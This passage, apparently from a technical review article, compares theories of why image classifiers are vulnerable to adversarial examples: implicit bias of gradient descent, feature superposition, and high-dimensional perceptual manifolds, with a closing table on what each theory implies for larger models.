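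The theorem covers only attacks on the training examples, and only small datasets, usually with fewer examples than dimensions. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed both limits for data that form k well-separated clusters in d dimensions. They proved that gradient descent finds a network that classifies new examples accurately, but that a change of about √(d/k) fools it on nearly all of them. If the clusters are compact, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example is much harder to fool.

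The trained network is vulnerable because it responds to all k cluster directions at once. An attacker can shift the input slightly in each direction, and the effects add up. In the robust network, only the neuron for the input's own cluster is active, so shifting the input in the other directions has no effect.

These are the clearest proofs that training itself can cause the vulnerability, but they concern two-layer networks, idealized artificial data and gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Nobody has proved the same for a deep network trained on photographs. In experiments, Vardi and colleagues found that their single pattern still caused two-layer networks to misclassify almost all examples when the dataset was much larger than the theorem allows.

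### Interference between features that share neurons

Networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons. They do this by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations instead of a neuron of its own. Researchers call this superposition. The directions cannot all be perpendicular, so activating one feature slightly activates others. If feature i has activation a_i and direction v_i, each of length 1, the network's reading of feature j is

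a_j + the sum over all other features i of a_i · (v_j · v_i)

The second part is interference. It stays small on ordinary inputs because they activate few features at once, but an attacker can activate many. Suppose 200 other features each overlap with feature j by 0.05, and the attacker activates each of them by 0.05. Together they raise the reading of feature j by 200 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.5, although none of the 200 has changed much.

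*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that very small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples when superposition formed, but is cautious about extending this to real models. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that adversarial training also reduced superposition. When they adversarially trained small networks that store up to 100 features in 20 neurons, the networks stored fewer features.

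Gorton and Lewis also compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18, using a method that breaks activations down into separate features. The method worked better on the robust versions, which suggests that their features overlap less. A PGD attack raised the average number of active features in the last part of the network from 126 to 351. But no one yet knows how to change superposition directly in a real network, so they could not test whether reducing it would make the network robust.

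The most detailed tests come from Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They built small networks in which they could calculate the best attack from the feature directions. Attacks found by PGD matched it closely, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. When a network had enough dimensions to keep all the classes perpendicular, 1,000 attack attempts produced no adversarial example.

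They also found a possible reason why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs were independent, networks arranged their features differently from one training run to the next, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations between inputs led every network to nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

The evidence from real images is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and measured how well the overlap between classes predicted an attack's side effects on other classes. When they squeezed the ten classes into two dimensions, the correlation was 0.89, but with ten dimensions it was only 0.16. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have hundreds of dimensions and are still easy to fool, so overlap between classes cannot be the main cause of their vulnerability. Overlap between features in earlier layers might be, but that is harder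 to measure. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues looked at every input that a network would place in a class, including inputs that no camera would produce. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as

{ x in [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

where D is the number of values in a picture. The manifold for "cat" therefore contains everything that the network is more than 90% sure is a cat.

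To explore it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is sure enough, then repeat this up to a million times. They measure how many dimensions the resulting pictures occupy with the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

where each λ is the variance of the pictures along one of D perpendicular directions. If the pictures vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. If one of the ten has a variance of 1 and the other nine have 0.1, the ratio is only 3.3, because most of the variation is in one direction.

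| Pictures | Participation ratio | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures of one CIFAR-10 class | about 10 | 3,072 |
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | about 3,060 | 3,072 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | about 250 | 3,072 |
| Natural pictures of one kind of scene | about 20 | 150,528 |
| CLIP | over 135,000 | 150,528 |

The standard network classified 94.78% of unaltered test pictures correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0%. Its "cat" manifold extends in almost every direction of the space, and samples from it look like noise. CLIP has no fixed classes, so Salvatore and colleagues used pictures whose embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with a caption. These pictures also look like noise, but CLIP matches them to the caption much more strongly than it matches real photographs, which typically score about 0.3 with a simple caption.

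A second measure, which compares the distances between neighbouring samples, also shows a large gap, with at least 500 dimensions for the standard CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for natural pictures.

Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so if the set of inputs a network confidently labels as cats (its "cat" manifold) is high-dimensional, it would include exponentially many inputs that no person would call cats. Salvatore and colleagues believe this is the origin of adversarial examples, because if the manifold fills nearly the whole input space, every picture of a dog must lie close to it.

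### From dimension to distance

A simple geometric model makes the argument more precise. Salvatore and colleagues replaced the manifold with an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, with d dimensions and a random centre. The expected squared distance from a random point to it is

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the ellipsoid's effective radius. The first part covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. In each of them, the point and the centre are two random numbers between 0 and 1, whose squared difference averages 1/6. The second part is the distance that remains if the point lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge in the other directions.

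For CIFAR-10, an ellipsoid with 20 dimensions gives a squared distance of about 509, almost the same as between two random points. An ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions gives about 50. The ellipsoid model gets the direction of the effect right, but not its size. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, whereas changing every value by 8/255 gives a distance of only 1.74, so real networks must be even easier to fool than the ellipsoid suggests.

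Salvatore and colleagues then tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks. Those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional manifolds, and random noise lay further from them. The average squared distance was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional manifolds and fell towards zero for the highest. ImageNet networks showed the same trends. In the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, a few samples from the lowest-dimensional manifolds looked like a horse, a dog or a deer. The dimensions of these manifolds, measured by participation ratio, were 140, 133 and 80.

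### Does dimension cause fragility or accompany it?

The way Salvatore and colleagues collect samples makes the correlation hard to interpret. Every sample starts as fresh noise, which varies equally in all 3,072 directions, and the search stops as soon as the network's confidence reaches 90%. In a fragile network, a tiny change is enough to reach that threshold, so the samples are still almost pure noise and their participation ratio is close to 3,072. A robust network requires much larger changes. If these follow patterns that many samples share, the ratio falls. Robustness and measured dimension would then be correlated whatever causes the fragility.

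One control experiment fits this reading. When CLIP was given a string of random letters instead of a caption, the manifold had about the same dimension as for real descriptions. High dimension may be another way of saying that a small change to almost any input can produce any answer.

Dimension and robustness are also only loosely linked within a single network. One of the 18 networks had become much more robust, with a robust accuracy of 43%, but its participation ratio was still 1,397 for dogs and 3,016 for frogs. Its "frog" manifold remained nearly as high-dimensional as those of a standard network.

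None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to lower the dimension of its manifolds. Researchers could test whether high dimension causes vulnerability by training a network to have low-dimensional manifolds, without using adversarial images, and then attacking it. The dimension measures how much more a network classifies as a cat than a person does, but it has not yet been shown to cause the vulnerability.

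### Which explanations compete

Many of these explanations are compatible. In the data Frei and colleagues study, the combined direction of all the clusters predicts the label almost perfectly, but a small change along it reverses the network's answer. This direction is what Ilyas and colleagues would call a useful but fragile feature, and gradient descent provably comes to rely on it. Superposition could make a network respond to many unrelated directions at once, which might give it high-dimensional manifolds.

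Researchers disagree about whether fragility is inevitable. Some of the geometric theories from 2018 imply that every classifier with a realistic error rate is fragile. The proofs by Vardi and Frei concern data for which robust networks exist but training fails to find them. People can recognize attacked pictures, which suggests that natural photographs are more like the data in these proofs.

Researchers also disagree about what the relabelled pictures contain. Ilyas and colleagues think they contain fragile patterns that belong to the data, so a robust network has to give up useful information. Gorton and Lewis think the attack combines traces of ordinary features that happen to overlap inside the network. If they are right, a network with enough room to keep its features separate could use all of them and still be robust. Salvatore and colleagues object to Ilyas and colleagues' view because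 the whole manifolds of robust networks shrink, which goes beyond ignoring certain features.

### What the explanations imply for larger models

Most of this research makes no explicit forecast about size, so several entries in the table are inferences.

| Explanation | Expected effect of a larger model with standard training |
|---|---|
| Linearity | Little, if the model still behaves almost linearly |
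| High-dimensional geometry | A small gain as errors become rarer |
| Need for more data | None from size alone |
| Useful but fragile features | None, since a larger model can learn more of them |
| Law of robustness | Makes a smooth fit possible but does not ensure it |
| Implicit bias | None from extra width |
| Interference | A gain only if dimensions grow faster than features |
| Perceptual manifolds | A gain only if their dimension falls |

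Making errors rarer would improve robustness very little. In the bell-curve example with 3,072 dimensions, cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.01% raises the upper limit on the average distance to an error only from 0.059 to 0.080.

White-box attacks succeed almost completely on standard image models of every size tested. Nearly all the theories are consistent with this result, so it does little to show which are right. Results from adversarial training are more informative. Larger networks gain more from it when they also have more data, as expected if robustness requires both more examples and more weights. The theories of fragile features and implicit bias explain something these two requirements don't, which is why standard training leaves even very large models so vulnerable. They describe which solutions training tends to find when a model could learn several.
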